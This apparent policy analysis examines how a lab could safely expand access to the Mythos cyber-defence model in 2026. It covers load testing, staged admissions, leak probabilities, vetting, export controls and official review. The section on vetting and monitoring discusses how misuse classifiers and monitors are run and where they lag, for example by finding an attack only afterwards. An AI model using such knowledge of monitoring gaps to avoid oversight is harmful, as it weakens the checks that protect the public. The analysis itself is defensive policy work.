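A good load test replays recorded sessions, with histories as long as the real ones, and keeps adding sessions until the service misses its promised speed. Testing only the expected load can be misleading. The large fleet in the earlier example copes well with 120 organisations but is full at 125, so a lab could pass a test at 120 without learning how close it was to failure. The lab can run the test at night, when it has spare chips.

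Even a good test depends on a guess about what the newcomers will do, but admitting them in stages replaces some of that guesswork with measurements. In the example with a reservation, suppose the lab plans to admit 10 organisations, then 20, then 40. After the second stage, it finds that the 30 newcomers use 24 units at peak, or 0.8 each. At that rate, it has room for only 18 of the remaining 40, and the other 22 have to wait until it has more chips. If the 30 had used 12 units, the lab could have admitted all 40 straight away.

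The stages need to be long enough for people to start using the model properly. Since Glasswing members took some weeks to reach large-scale use, a gap of a month seems more sensible than a few days. The first 10 organisations would still have started at once, and the last 40 would have started two months later, which is a much smaller loss to those 40 than an open-ended refusal.

A few heavy users could still make the forecast wrong. If 2 of the 70 organisations will send most of the requests and the lab admits organisations in random order, there is a 32% chance that neither is among the first 30. The lab should therefore set a rate limit for each new organisation and raise it only after observing its use. The limits also protect other customers if a new flaw makes everyone scan at once.

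The stopping rule has to be specific enough to prevent later disputes. For example, admissions could pause if the model's output speed for the government drops below 30 tokens per second in the busiest hour on two days in a week, or if utilisation of the shared capacity passes 80%. The lab should also agree in advance whose work it will slow while it fixes the problem. Pausing admissions is much easier than withdrawing access from an organisation that has already built its security work around the model.

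### Vetting, monitoring and incident response

Misuse seems to have been the officials' greater concern, and spare chips do not prevent it. The number of organisations is a poor guide to computing load but a better guide to the risk of misuse, because each one brings its own staff, passwords and contractors. Someone got into Mythos without permission on the day it launched.

Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is

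1 − 0.99^n,

where n is the number of organisations. That is 39% with 50 organisations and 70% with 120. To keep the overall chance at 39%, the lab would have to cut each organisation's risk from 1% to about 0.42%. The 1% is invented, and real leaks may share a cause, such as a contractor who works for several customers. But an expansion from 50 to 120 needs safeguards more than twice as good just to leave this risk unchanged.

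Vetting takes staff time. If checking one applicant takes 40 hours, checking 70 takes 2,800 hours, which would keep ten people busy for about seven weeks. When the 150 organisations announced in June could join therefore depended partly on how quickly Anthropic could check them.

Monitoring for misuse needs both people and chips. In a 2025 paper, Anthropic found that its constitutional classifiers, AI filters that screen prompts and answers, increased the compute needed for inference by 23.7%. If the filters ran on the same chips as the model, they would raise a fleet's utilization from 80% to 99%. Anthropic has since developed filters that need much less compute, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than the public version. An assessor should still check whether the lab's capacity figures account for the compute used in monitoring.

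The compute needed for monitoring also depends on when the monitor reads the work. Only 1.2 million of the 101 million tokens in the overnight scan are new. A monitor that reads the finished record once processes only those new tokens, but it may find an attack only after it has happened. One that checks every call against the full history has to process up to 101 million tokens, unless it can reuse a cache.

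Staff then have to review the sessions the monitor flags. This is unusually hard with Mythos because a defender searching for an exploitable flaw does much the same work as an attacker. If each organisation runs 500 sessions a day and the monitor flags one in a thousand, staff get 25 alerts a day with 50 organisations and 60 with 120.

A small team also copes worse with growth than a large fleet. The queueing formula for one server applies to a team that handles one incident at a time. If incidents take up 40% of the team's time with 50 organisations, they will take up 96% with 120, and the average incident will take 15 times as long to resolve. A large fleet would hardly slow under the same growth. Anthropic could therefore have had plenty of chips for 120 organisations but too few investigators, and officials who asked only about compute would have missed the shortage.

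Past incidents would help an assessor judge how many investigators are enough. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The version of the White House framework that companies saw in August had no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios. A simple stopping rule for safety could pause admissions whenever serious alerts go unreviewed for more than a day.

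### Agencies that could not use Mythos

While officials worried that other customers would crowd out the government, many federal agencies could not use Mythos at all. Five people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had not properly briefed agencies' technology chiefs on how to get the model or use it on their networks (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 10 June 2026).

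Some of the technology chiefs wanted instructions, and others wanted to know why they had no access. One source said that many were "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used the model, and that there was a general prohibition on dealing further with Anthropic. Anthropic held its own briefings for the technology chiefs in early May.

The anonymous sources did not all agree. One said that the cyber office had sometimes lobbied for wider access, and that Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet", because an agency still has to confirm each flaw and decide what to do about it. Some agencies were less eager for the model than others.

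Even CISA did not get full access to Mythos Preview until around 10 June, two months after the launch, and it still lacked clear guidance, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. By then about 200 organisations had access.

If few agencies were using Mythos in the spring, the government's share of the load was probably small outside the intelligence agencies, and reserving capacity for it would have taken little compute. But the government's demand was about to grow. In early June Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of advanced AI by the military and intelligence agencies. An assessor would need demand forecasts from both the government and the 70 newcomers.

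DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) attributes the NSA's partial loss of access in June to the government's own restrictions, rather than to too many customers sharing the chips. Officials had opposed the April expansion partly to keep the NSA's service from getting worse. Eight weeks later, the White House's limits harmed that service more visibly than other customers are known to have done.

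### How the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its place

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost promised access before it had begun to use it. After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic invited the European Commission to arrange access for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not have active access.

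The Commerce Department's order of 12 June then stopped Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that ENISA was cut off, while some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview. ENISA had nothing to fall back on because it had not already been using the preview.

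ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, about three months after selected partners got it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer version 5.1.

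The formal export controls were in force for 18 days of that wait. Techzine reports that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US organisations after the controls ended, and that Anthropic and the EU spent months negotiating the nature and scope of ENISA's access. None of these reports mentions a shortage of chips. The Commission plans to have a secure testing platform by the end of 2026, which could let it avoid renegotiating the same safeguards for the next model.

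### The case for official review

A lab has reasons to admit too many customers. It earns money from each one, and others suffer some of the harm if an intelligence agency gets slow service or someone uses a stolen login to attack a hospital. Officials may also know things that even an honest lab would struggle to find out, such as how urgently an agency needs the model or which applicant has a hostile intelligence service in its network.

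A regular review could also be less disruptive than what happened in 2026. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the Anthropic episode showed the voluntary approach failing, and that the country needs the kind of body that the June order was written to avoid. It warns that unpredictable pauses in access to American models push foreign customers towards Chinese ones. *The Anthropic episode*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggests that the officials behind the June shutdown had a safety concern and used export control because no other legal tool was immediately available, which would explain why the order singled out foreigners.

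This is a good argument for having some procedure but a weaker one for reviewing computing capacity. Most customers can judge slow service for themselves and leave, as Retool did. But a security review protects outsiders who have no contract with the lab and can't leave. Unlike most customers, the government may have no equal substitute for Mythos in an emergency, but a contract or a rated order can deal with that.

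### Conflict of interest, secrecy and delay

When the government is also a customer, it gains from keeping other customers out. On the day in April when reports of its objection came out, the White House was also drafting guidance to let agencies adopt Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). Officials may have acted in good faith, but outsiders could not tell whether they were protecting national security or the government's own access to limited capacity.

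The June order's procedure creates the same conflict. The director of the NSA, which uses such models, decides which ones are covered, in consultation with other officials. The government then gets access before any other trusted partner and helps choose who gets it next. Moving the job to the Commerce Department's testing body, as Mowshowitz suggests doing with pre-release reviews, would reduce the conflict but not end it, because testers also need compute.

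Secrecy makes the conflict harder to check. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry don't know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. Officials have a fair reason to classify tests of a model's cyber abilities, because the results could help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules for admitting customers. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarking and the threshold but not the framework.

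Critics also doubt that companies can decline. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the question of who may use these models is moving out of open politics and into national security. Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on why the US should lift its Fable and Mythos export ban* reports that foreign governments are alarmed that the US could revoke access case by case.

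Delaying an expansion harms defenders because they find flaws later. By Anthropic's count, the first 50 or so Mythos partners found an average of roughly 100 serious flaws each per month. If the 70 applicants had been as productive, each month of waiting would have postponed the discovery of about 7,000 flaws. The true number was probably much smaller, because different organisations often find the same flaw, later applicants may have had less code to search, and Anthropic says that patching is now the bottleneck. But even a tenth of that number would be a lot of flaws to leave undiscovered while officials assess whether the provider has enough chips.

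A capacity review could avoid most of this delay if it had a deadline. The lab already has the figures, so ten working days should be enough to check them. The first stage of admissions would go ahead unless officials gave written reasons to stop it. Officials could publish the questions but keep the lab's answers confidential, so that applicants could see what standard they faced. If the only problem is the government's own service, officials could reserve the capacity they need and pay for it, as any other large customer would.
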